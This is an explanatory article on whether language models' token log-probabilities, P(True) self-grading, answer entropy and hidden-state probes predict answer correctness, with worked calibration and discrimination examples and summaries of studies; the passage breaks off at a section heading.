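# Token log-probabilities as predictors of whether a language model's answer is correct

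## How token probabilities become a confidence score, and how the score is tested

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of those tokens is added to the text. The probability of the chosen token is a by-product of writing, and it looks like a measure of how likely the reply is to be right, which users want to know. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) calls it the only confidence signal that exists by construction, whereas someone has to ask a model to state its confidence in words.

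People often confuse two tests of a confidence score, though a score can do well on one and fail the other. The first is whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. The second is whether the score matches how often answers are right, so that about four in five answers with a score of 0.8 are correct.

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers make a post-trained model by training a base model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This training can change how well the model's probabilities predict whether its answers are correct, as it did for GPT-4.

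### From raw scores to log-probabilities

For every token in the vocabulary the network first produces a raw score, or logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The exponential makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the terms add up to 1. T is the temperature, and at T = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. For example, three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 in a three-token vocabulary have probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1. The probabilities flatten to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at T = 2, and sharpen to about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. The order of the tokens stays the same at every temperature.

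Changing the temperature afterwards does not require the logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives exactly the same numbers as dividing the logits by T. This requires the probabilities of all the tokens, and commercial services return only a few of them.

A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to a token, given the prompt and everything written so far. A probability of 1 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes −0.105, 0.5 becomes −0.693, and 0.01 becomes −4.6. In an example from OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a small model sorts headlines into four categories. For a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra, it answers "Art" with a logprob of −0.028, a probability of 97.23%. The next most likely answer,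 "Sports", has a logprob of −4.278, or 1.39%.

By default, vLLM, a program for running language models, returns logprobs computed from the model's raw output, before applying the temperature. If a user samples from the toy model above at T = 0.5, the logprob returned for the top token corresponds to a probability of 0.67, although the chance of drawing that token was 0.87. Users can change a setting to get the adjusted values instead. Two experiments that both used "token probabilities" may therefore have used different numbers.

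### From tokens to a whole answer

An answer usually has several tokens, so someone has to decide how to combine them. The most direct choice is the sequence likelihood, the product of the token probabilities:

P(answer | prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the probability of the token the model wrote, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In practice people add the logprobs, which gives the logarithm of the same product and avoids extremely small numbers.

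The trouble with a product is that every further token can only shrink it. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each have a sequence likelihood of about 0.00003, however good the answer is. Hence the length-normalized probability, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) = exp(average logprob)

The two methods can rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders, for example when one answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, and the other has five tokens at 0.9 each.

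| Answer | Sequence likelihood | Length-normalized probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens: 0.9, 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Five tokens: 0.9 each | 0.59 | 0.90 |

Sequence likelihood ranks the short answer higher, while length-normalized probability ranks the long one higher. Both rankings are valid because the first score is the product of the token probabilities, which measures how probable the whole string is, and the second is their geometric mean, which measures how probable a typical token is.

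Normalizing by length can hide a single doubtful token. If an answer has nine tokens at probability 1 and one at 0.01, its sequence likelihood is 0.01 but its geometric mean is 0.63. The average can therefore look fairly high even when the doubtful token is the year or name that determines whether the answer is correct.

Both scores look only at the tokens the model wrote. Token entropy looks at the alternatives as well. At one position it is

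H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. For the toy vocabulary it is 0.44 at T = 0.5, 0.83 at T = 1 and 1.02 at T = 2, against a maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens. Entropy can separate cases that a logprob cannot. Suppose the model writes a token with probability 0.5. If a single rival has the other half, the entropy is 0.69. If fifty rivals have 0.01 each, the entropy is 2.65, though the logprob of the written token is the same. To get one number for a whole answer, researchers still have to combine the positions somehow, for example by averaging, and a higher number now means *less* confidence.

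These two cases also show that temperature can change the ranking of answers, even though it never reorders the tokens at one position. If each token is a complete answer, the two answers tie at 0.5 when T = 1. At T = 0.5, the token with one rival stays at 0.5, while the token with fifty weak rivals rises to 0.98. At T = 2, the first token is still at 0.5 and the second falls to 0.12. The ranking therefore depends on a setting unrelated to whether either answer is correct.

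Changing the temperature also reorders answers in real data. *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) rescored answers at temperatures of 0.5, 2 and 5, for 13 combinations of a model and a collection of texts. The order changed in all 13, and its rank correlation with the original order ranged from 0.65 to 0.97. Rescoring usually did not improve how well the scores separated right from wrong answers. Compared with T = 1, separation was better in none of the 13 combinations at T = 0.5, five at T = 2 and four at T = 5.

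### Why a likely answer need not be a correct one

These scores measure how likely a particular wording is, given the prompt and the text so far. They are not defined as the probability that the answer is correct. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) says that the number reflects only the model's prediction that the response "follows" the prompt "according to the training data". A falsehood can therefore get a high probability if it is the usual continuation in that data.

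Part of the gap comes from tokens that have little to do with the question. Lin and colleagues imagine someone asking what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969. The reply repeats the date and names Buzz Aldrin before it mentions the Moon landing. Those extra words barely affect whether the reply answers the question, but their probabilities count fully toward the score. Unusual phrasing also lowers the score, even when the content is right.

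Different wordings of the same answer can also lower a confidence score, because the model's probability is split among them. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.2 to "The capital is Paris". It has put all its probability on one city, but the most likely wording scores only 0.5. According to Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, the key problem in evaluating language models is that one idea can be worded in many equivalent ways, and the best automatic tools for recognizing them are the models being tested.

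Answer tokens can also have a high probability when the answer is wrong, because each token's probability depends on the preceding text, which may already contain a mistake. A model that has just written "17 × 6 = 112" (the product is 102) will probably continue with "so the answer is 112" at a probability near 1, because that continuation fits the text. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to distinguish the probability of the tokens from the probability that the answer is correct.

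OpenAI's guide includes an example in which a model was given an article about Ada Lovelace and asked whether the article contained enough information to answer certain questions in full. OpenAI chose two of the questions because the article covered them only partly. The model answered "False" for one with a probability of 99.14% and "True" for the other with a probability of 99.59%. OpenAI correctly concludes that such a probability measures the model's certainty in its classification, not whether the classification is correct.

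Token probabilities may help predict whether an answer is correct because predicting text well sometimes requires knowing things. Mattei and Loureiro distinguish calibration on next-token prediction, the task models train on, from calibration on answers to questions, and note that language models are "somewhat" well calibrated on both after their initial training. The formulas don't guarantee calibration on answers, so experiments are needed to find out when it holds. The two kinds of calibration come closest when the wording cannot vary, as when the whole answer is the letter of a multiple-choice option, or the word "True" when the model is asked whether a proposed answer is correct (the score known as P(True)).

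### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between a score and the share of answers that are right at that score. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, if a model makes 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 of them should be correct. For perfect calibration this has to hold at every value p:

P(correct | score = p) = p

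Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank right answers above wrong ones. Only the order of the scores matters, so a score that ranges from 0.001 to 0.002 can discriminate perfectly.

Testing either property requires a score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. Most benchmarks already provide the judgment, so the test takes little extra work, but the documents released with new models rarely report it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

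The usual measures are easiest to follow on a small set. Here are ten invented answers, sorted by score. Six are right.

| 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

**Expected calibration error (ECE).** With real data hardly any two answers have exactly the same score, so one cannot check the definition value by value. Instead, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar scores and compare the average score in each bin with the share of right answers there:

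ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average score|

With five bins of equal width, the ten answers fall into the top three.

| Bin | Answers | Average score | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.17 + 0.4 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.16. In every bin, the average score exceeds the share of correct answers, so the scores are overconfident. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and its share of correct answers on the vertical axis. Perfectly calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, and overconfident bins lie below it.

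ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. For these same ten answers, it is 0.36 with ten bins of equal width and 0.27 with five bins of two answers each. The effect is exaggerated with only ten answers, but it does not vanish in larger sets. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of answers, so small differences in ECE between two papers may mean very little.

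ECE also requires a score between 0 and 1. Token entropy can exceed 1, so *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) first maps its uncertainty scores onto that range. The resulting ECE depends partly on the mapping.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answers at 0.97 and 0.94 each score higher than all four wrong ones. Those at 0.88, 0.78 and 0.74 each score higher than three, all but the wrong answer at 0.89, and the one at 0.58 scores higher than one. The right answer therefore scores higher in 18 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.75, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC can be computed from any confidence score, including raw logprobs or entropy with its sign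 reversed.

AUROC needs enough correct and incorrect answers to compare, and a very accurate model gives few incorrect ones. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), which tested models on medical examination questions and case descriptions, treats four errors per language as too few to judge how well a score separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between the confidence score and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The wrong answer at 0.89 adds 0.79 to the total, while the right answer at 0.97 adds less than 0.001. The average for the ten answers is 0.224.

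The Brier score is useful because it favors confidence scores that match how often answers are correct. If a group of answers is correct with frequency q and each gets the score p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. ECE is not one, as the constant score below shows. Some papers, such as *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), use another version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors over all the options of a multiple-choice question. This version ranges from 0 to 2, and an even guess among four options scores 0.75, so its figures are not comparable with those of the simple version.

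The same ten answers could be scored in two other ways. In the first, every right answer gets 0.99 and every wrong answer gets 0.95. In the second, all ten get 0.6, the fraction of the answers that are right.

| Scores | ECE (five bins) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.224 |
| 0.99 if right, 0.95 if wrong | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.361 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.240 |

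The scores in the second row rank the answers perfectly but are badly calibrated. Anyone who took 0.95 at face value would trust four answers that are all wrong. The constant score in the third row has the best ECE of the three, zero, but gives no information about which answers to trust. The original scores have the best Brier score because, although overconfident, they carry information about the individual answers.

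Real models can have scores similar to those in the second row. In the rheumatology test, the model Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331, so its probabilities were useful for ranking answers but misleading as percentages. Another model, Laya, gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.716, but only 9.6% of them were correct.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than a failure to separate right answers from wrong ones. With some labeled answers, one can map the second row's scores to new values, 0.99 to 1 and 0.95 to 0, which makes them perfectly calibrated without changing their order. No such mapping can help the constant score, because it gives right and wrong answers the same value. Adjusting the temperature is a related repair. Guo and colleagues fitted a single T on held-out labeled data, which cut one image classifier's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% without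 changing its chosen labels.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC the less useful measure for deployment. That seems right for a system that must act only when the chance of error is below, say, 2%, because its decision depends on the score's actual value. But a clinic where a doctor checks the least certain fifth of the answers needs only a good ranking, and an ECE of 0.331 doesn't matter for that purpose.

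## Anthropic's 2022 tests of answer letters and P(True)

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic ran a large set of experiments built around single-letter answers, reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, first on multiple-choice questions and then on grading their own free-form answers.

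### Letters instead of sentences

The multiple-choice questions came from five sources. BIG Bench is a large collection of tasks contributed by many research groups, and MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects. TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions, QuALITY tests the reading of long passages, and LogiQA tests logic. Each prompt gave the question, the lettered options, and then the word "Answer:". For example, the options for the first president of the United States were (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson. The researchers took the probability of each letter as the model's confidence in that option.

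In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on all five sources, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite wrong answers. Calibration almost always improved with model size. It also improved when the prompt included five solved examples (few-shot prompting) instead of none (zero-shot). The published evidence is mostly plotted curves, which show the direction of these effects more clearly than their size.

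The curves also make the model's calibration look slightly better than the usual measure does. Kadavath and colleagues drew them by pooling the probabilities of all the options, right and wrong, and sorting them into ten bins that each held the same number of probabilities. For the ECE, they followed convention and used only the most probable option for each question, which gave a larger error.

Across the tasks in BIG Bench, the researchers found no noticeable correlation between the model's accuracy on a task and its calibration on that task. A model can do badly on a task and still give its answers probabilities that match its success rate.

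Calibration was clearly worse in BIG Bench's default format, which lists the options without letters and has the model write out its choice. Kadavath and colleagues expected this because different wordings of an answer split its probability, a problem that *Surface Form Competition* (2021) had already described. Lettered options remove most of this problem. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), every model tested put nearly 100% of the probability on the listed choices when the prompt showed lettered options and one solved example, but accuracy did not always rise with it.

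The older method, cloze prompting, scores the text of each option separately, so the options are compared only by their final scores. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) points out that when all the options are in one prompt, the model can compare them before it produces a letter. Using letters also removes the need to choose between summing and averaging logprobs.

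Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a reason why a base model's letter probabilities should match its success rates. Training lowers the model's loss, which is the negative logprob of the token that came next. Suppose that on a set of two-option questions a model gives its choice a probability of 0.7 but is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696. Changing every 0.7 to 0.6 would lower the loss to 0.673. Correcting this kind of miscalibration is therefore an easy way to lower the loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a well-trained base model should have few such easy improvements left.

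They acknowledge a gap in the argument, which assumes that training finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, both on the training text overall and on the particular questions being tested. The argument also does not cover a model that is later trained for a different objective.

### "None of the above"

Good calibration among listed options requires only comparing them with each other. A model may rate Washington a far better answer than Michael Jackson without being able to determine whether Washington is right. To test whether models could determine this, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which became the correct answer whenever it replaced the correct option.

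Accuracy on MMLU fell substantially and calibration got much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and including five or twenty solved examples in the prompt did not correct this bias. The change may have made some questions ambiguous, since a few have no uniquely correct answer once an option is removed, but the researchers considered the change sensible for the vast majority of MMLU.

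Newer models have the same weakness. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions screened for suitability. Scores dropped by roughly 30–50% when "none of the above" was the right answer. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1% to 60.3%. When the phrase replaced a wrong option, scores hardly changed. Scores fell least in mathematics, presumably because a model can work out the answer first and then find that it is not listed.

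Tam and colleagues also measured the probability that GPT-4o mini assigned to the letter it chose. Across subjects, this confidence was only about 0.03 lower on average when "none of the above" was correct, while accuracy fell much more. A user watching the logprobs would have had almost no warning of that fall. The calibration that Kadavath and colleagues found with lettered options thus depends on the right answer being one of the options.

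### How P(True) works

Most questions people ask a model have no list of options. Kadavath and colleagues got around this by turning any answer into a question with two options:

1. Ask the question and sample an answer, such as "George Washington was the first president."
2. Write a new prompt with the question and this proposed answer, and ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False.
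3. End the prompt with "The proposed answer is:" and read the probabilities of the two options as the next piece of text.
4. Divide the probability of "True" by the sum of the two.

The result is P(True). If the model gives 0.56 to (A), 0.14 to (B) and the remaining 0.30 to other continuations, P(True) is 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80. Because both probabilities come from the same softmax, the total over the vocabulary cancels and only the difference between the two logits matters:

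P(True) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_A − z_B)))

P(True) is above 0.5 exactly when the logit for "True" is the higher one.

Later studies calculate the score differently. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) asks the model for "Yes" or "No", reads the 20 most likely tokens at the first position, and assigns zero probability to either word if it is not among them. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of each word, such as "True" with a leading space and "TRUE". Others skip the division and use the raw probability of "yes". These methods agree when nearly all the probability is on the two expected words, but can differ a good deal otherwise.

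Every variant of P(True) requires a second pass through the model, because the score does not use the probabilities produced while writing the answer. A 300-word answer and a one-word answer therefore get the same kind of score, and there is no need to decide how to combine the probabilities of their tokens.

### Grading human answers, then the model's own

The researchers first tried the True/False format on answers that people had written. For each BIG Bench question, they took the correct option and one randomly chosen wrong option, and asked the model about each separately. The 52-billion-parameter model was quite well calibrated, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. So it could judge a single proposed answer reasonably well, even though it handled "none of the above" badly.

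Anthropic next tested P(True) on answers that the models had sampled themselves at a temperature of 1. The tasks included trivia questions (TriviaQA), guessing a missing word in a passage (Lambada), arithmetic, school mathematics problems with written reasoning (GSM8K), and short Python programs (HumanEval). Zero-shot P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. On arithmetic, almost all answers scored above 50%, whether right or wrong. The largest model still tended to give noticeably higher scores to right answers than to wrong ones, so its scores were useful for ranking answers even though they were unreliable as probabilities.

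Some of the runs called zero-shot still used a fixed prompt with six handwritten examples, three true and three false, which was the first prompt the researchers tried. The few-shot runs instead used examples from the same task, usually twenty. These examples made P(True) reasonably well calibrated but had less effect on AUROC.

A later experiment suggests why examples would help in this lopsided way. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 proposed conclusions from logical premises, half of them valid, and asked for YES or NO. The model answered YES every time because the YES logit was always higher than the NO logit, with a mean difference 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Yet the size of the difference ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887.

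Adding four worked examples moved that average almost exactly to zero and raised accuracy from 50% to 81.9%, but the AUROC on the same items rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The examples had mostly shifted all the scores together, which changes their values but not their order. Subtracting the median difference, which relies on knowing that half the conclusions were valid, was enough to raise accuracy to 81.0%. The twenty examples in the Anthropic experiments may have worked partly in the same way, by showing the model how often answers to that kind of question are right.

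The parallel is not exact, since Villuri and colleagues tested synthetic logic problems and models of at most 8 billion parameters, and the conclusions were not the model's own answers. Still, one of their results is a reason for caution when reading P(True) from letters. When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" for an unsupported one, its AUROC fell to 0.03 in one ordering of the options. It ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, which shifting the scores cannot fix.

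### Showing the model its other answers

P(True) improved again when Kadavath and colleagues showed the model five of its own sampled answers before asking whether one of them was correct. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. In the prompt, they list the "brainstormed ideas" James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington, then ask whether James Monroe is correct.

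Unlike a single answer, the list gives a rough picture of how the model's probability is spread over possible answers, since Jefferson appears twice and everyone else once. It also presents the competing answers, as a multiple-choice question does. The method helped on all the short-answer tasks. It helped less on GSM8K and HumanEval, where each sample is a whole solution or program and two correct samples can look quite different.

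Combining twenty examples with the five samples gave the best Brier score on every task. Brier scores show the effect of model size less clearly, because small models were nearly always wrong on the difficult tasks, and a model that is right 2% of the time can get an excellent score of about 0.02 by giving every answer a P(True) of 0.02. The researchers therefore compared the accuracy of all answers with that of answers whose P(True) exceeded 0.5. The selected answers were right much more often, and the difference grew with model size. The researchers concluded that as models got larger, they improved even faster at checking answers than at producing them.

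Later tests on post-trained models give exact figures for P(True). In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) had models write free-form replies, averaging 198 tokens, to MMLU questions. Another model with access to the correct answers graded the replies. They also tested models on Spider, a set of tasks that require turning a question into a database query. Their version of P(True) was the probability of "yes".

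| Model | Task | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 0.807 | 0.219 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MMLU | 0.707 | 0.197 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Spider | 0.810 | 0.339 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Spider | 0.891 | 0.352 |

Of the four, Llama on Spider had the best ranking but the worst calibration, so its P(True) is more useful for choosing which queries to check first than for estimating how many are correct.

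A second pass is not always worth the extra computation. Phalod compared P(True) with scores from the first pass on multiple-choice questions, where each model picked the option whose text had the highest average logprob. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the average-based confidence of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.555, barely better than guessing, while P(True) reached 0.886. On TruthfulQA, the same model improved only from 0.593 to 0.667, and AUROC fell for two other models. TinyLlama's fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so its wrong answers usually got a higher P(True) than its right ones.

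For another model, the wording of the prompt determined whether P(True) beat the average-based score. On TruthfulQA with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.548 with the default prompt and 0.620 with a prompt that presented the task as an audit, while the average-based score had an AUROC of 0.611. Summed logprobs were often the better choice on that benchmark. The results fit the idea that checking helps most with slips, since a model that has absorbed a popular misconception may well state it and then confirm it.

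### Simpler signals: loss and entropy

Kadavath and colleagues also tested signals that don't require asking the model a second question. They wanted these signals to separate right answers from wrong ones, but did not aim for calibration. The simplest was the loss on the model's top answer (generated at temperature 0), averaged over its tokens. This is the average logprob with its sign reversed, so it ranks answers exactly as length-normalized probability does. It separated right answers from wrong ones to some extent. On TriviaQA, correct answers tended to have lower losses, and on HumanEval the model did badly on every problem where the loss was high.

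They considered summing the loss instead, which is equivalent to using sequence likelihood. They decided against it because harder programming problems need longer programs, so a summed score could appear to detect errors when it mostly measured length. This was an argument rather than an experimental result, and length matters less in some tasks, such as those where every answer is a name.

The third signal was answer entropy, which applies the idea of token entropy to whole answers:

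H(A | Q) = average of −ln P(answer | question) over sampled answers

The researchers estimated the entropy of the model's answers from 200 samples per question. They reasoned that a model that has learned the answer will keep giving it, while a model that is fabricating one will give a different answer each time. As predicted, entropy on TriviaQA was lower on average for the questions the model answered correctly.

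On HumanEval the method got worse as models got larger. The larger models solved harder problems, but often with many different correct programs. A model that divides its probability equally among ten correct programs has an answer entropy of ln 10, or about 2.3, while a model that always writes the same faulty program has an entropy of 0, which would indicate complete certainty. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that answer entropy is not a robust sign of knowledge, especially as models grow. A related test, which put 30 samples into one prompt and measured the average loss over all of them, failed on HumanEval in the same way.

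P(True) scores each answer separately, whereas answer entropy has a single value for the whole question. Entropy therefore cannot be used to choose between a right and a wrong answer to the same question.

### How far models "know what they know"

The "mostly" in the title of the 2022 paper, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know", is a necessary qualification. Nearly all the experiments used base models, but most people use models that have had further training. Kadavath and colleagues expected such models to be less well calibrated, and a quick test of one confirmed it, though adjusting the temperature largely corrected this. Their good P(True) values also depended on labeled examples from the same task, which a user with a new kind of question may not have.

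A model also finds its own answers harder to judge than answers from elsewhere, because any wrong answer it produces is one it found plausible. The researchers had models of every size grade samples from models of every size. Samples from smaller models were easier to classify whichever model graded them, and larger models were better graders. A high AUROC can therefore mean either that the grader is good or that the mistakes are obvious, so comparisons between graders need to use the same answers.

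Xiao and colleagues tested whether a model has special insight into its own answers by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict both their own and each other's correctness on MMLU questions. Qwen, the stronger model on MMLU, predicted Llama's results better than Llama did. When the models saw only the questions, they did about equally well, and neither had an advantage in predicting itself. Their apparent self-knowledge was mostly knowledge of the subject and of which questions are hard.

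That may go slightly too far for factual questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's hidden states (its internal activations) rather than its output. A probe reading one model's hidden states predicted a second model's correctness about as well as a probe reading the second model's own. But the models were either all right or all wrong on roughly 80% of factual questions, so predicting one model's correctness usually meant predicting another's too. On the factual questions where they disagreed, a model's own hidden states gave a modest advantage of about 5%. They gave no advantage in mathematics. Whether the signal is available only from the model itself matters little to someone who only wants to catch errors, and these results suggest that a stronger model can often do the checking.

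The 2022 paper also introduced P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, which a model estimates from the question alone. It usually comes from an extra output layer that researchers train on the model's past successes and failures, so users can't compute it from the log-probabilities that a service returns.

### *Inside-Out*: three output scores against a probe

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) directly compared sequence likelihood, length-normalized probability and P(True) in *Inside-Out*. They used three post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, and about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, and they added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model had never produced it. Another language model labeled each answer right or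 wrong.

They then took every pair of a right and a wrong answer to the same question and counted how often the right one scored higher. The resulting fraction, K, resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question, and ties count as failures. For a fourth score, they trained a linear probe on hidden states, using 2,000 other questions of the same four types.

One question shows how far the four scores can differ. It asks which company makes the Volvo B58. The right answer is Volvo's bus division, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

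| Answer | Correct? | Sequence likelihood | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
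| **K** | | 3/8 | 2/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Both production scores are much higher for "BMW". P(True) does better, giving 0.980 to "Volvo Buses", an answer the model never wrote in 1,000 attempts, but it gives "BMW Group" the same score. The probe orders all eight pairs correctly, even though its values are all below 0.5, so taking them literally would mean rejecting every answer.

Over the whole test, P(True) beat the other two output scores in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The probe beat P(True) in all 12 as well, by a relative average of 40% (57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama). For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated the reference answer.

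Gekhman and colleagues use the term "hidden knowledge" for information that is in the model's internal states but that its output probabilities do not reflect. Villuri and colleagues dispute how much is hidden. In their logic task, the probe's AUROC exceeded that of the YES and NO logits by 0.076 for the smallest model and by 0.008 for the model with 8 billion parameters. They attribute most of the apparent gap to the misplaced threshold.

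That explanation cannot account for the *Inside-Out* result. K depends only on the order of the answers, which stays the same when every logit difference shifts by the same amount. The results more likely disagree because the tasks differ. One requires checking a conclusion against premises in the prompt, and the other requires recalling facts such as who made an obscure bus. The *Inside-Out* probe was also trained on labeled answers to the same four types of question, while P(True) had no training for the task. A user who receives only log-probabilities cannot run the probe. Of the remaining scores, P(True) was best at ordering answers to these factual questions, but it requires a second prompt.

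## Comparing different questions and comparing answers to one question

*Inside-Out* compared right and wrong answers to the same question. Most of the other AUROC values so far come from comparing answers to different questions, because the benchmarks had one answer per question. A score can be useful for one kind of comparison and useless for the other. A company that wants an expert to check its model's least certain replies has to compare replies to different questions, while a program that samples ten solutions to one problem and keeps the best has to compare answers to the same question.

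In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) found that answers with higher sequence likelihood were usually more often correct across the questions in a benchmark, but that likelihood barely predicted which of 32 answers to the same question were correct. Yet Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) raised accuracy by using token probabilities to rank attempts at the same question in *Deep Think with Confidence*, a method first released in August 2025. Later experiments help explain how both results can hold.

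### Four levels of comparison

A decoding method is a rule for turning next-token probabilities into text. Zenn and Geiping used eight. Four of them work one token at a time: low-temperature sampling, and three methods that exclude unlikely tokens in different ways. The other four look for whole answers with a high sequence likelihood. Best-of-N samples N answers and keeps the likeliest, and beam search extends several partial answers in parallel. The last two sample from a "power distribution", which raises the likelihood of every possible answer to a power α and rescales the results:

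p_α(answer) = p(answer)^α / Σ p(any answer)^α

Choosing likely tokens one at a time can miss the most likely answer. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and that A has ten equally likely continuations while B has only one. This approach favors A, but each answer that starts with A has a probability of 0.06, while the one that starts with B has a probability of 0.4.

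Zenn and Geiping tested base and post-trained models of at most 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. They used up to 500 prompts from each of six benchmarks: MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical examinations), HumanEval, three subjects from MMLU, and IFEval (following explicit instructions about a reply's form). They compared likelihood with correctness at four levels.

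| What varies | What stays the same | Are likelier answers more often right? |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Model, benchmark, decoding method | Usually |
| A setting of the decoding method | Model, benchmark, decoding method | About as often as not |
| The decoding method | Model, benchmark | Not consistently |
| The sampled answer | All of these and the question | On average no, except on MATH500 |

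The middle rows suggest that making a model's output more probable is not a reliable way to raise accuracy. Changing a setting, such as the number of samples in best-of-N, could almost always produce more probable answers, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat plain sampling at a temperature of 0.25, even when Zenn and Geiping chose each method's best setting after seeing the results.

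### Across the questions of a benchmark

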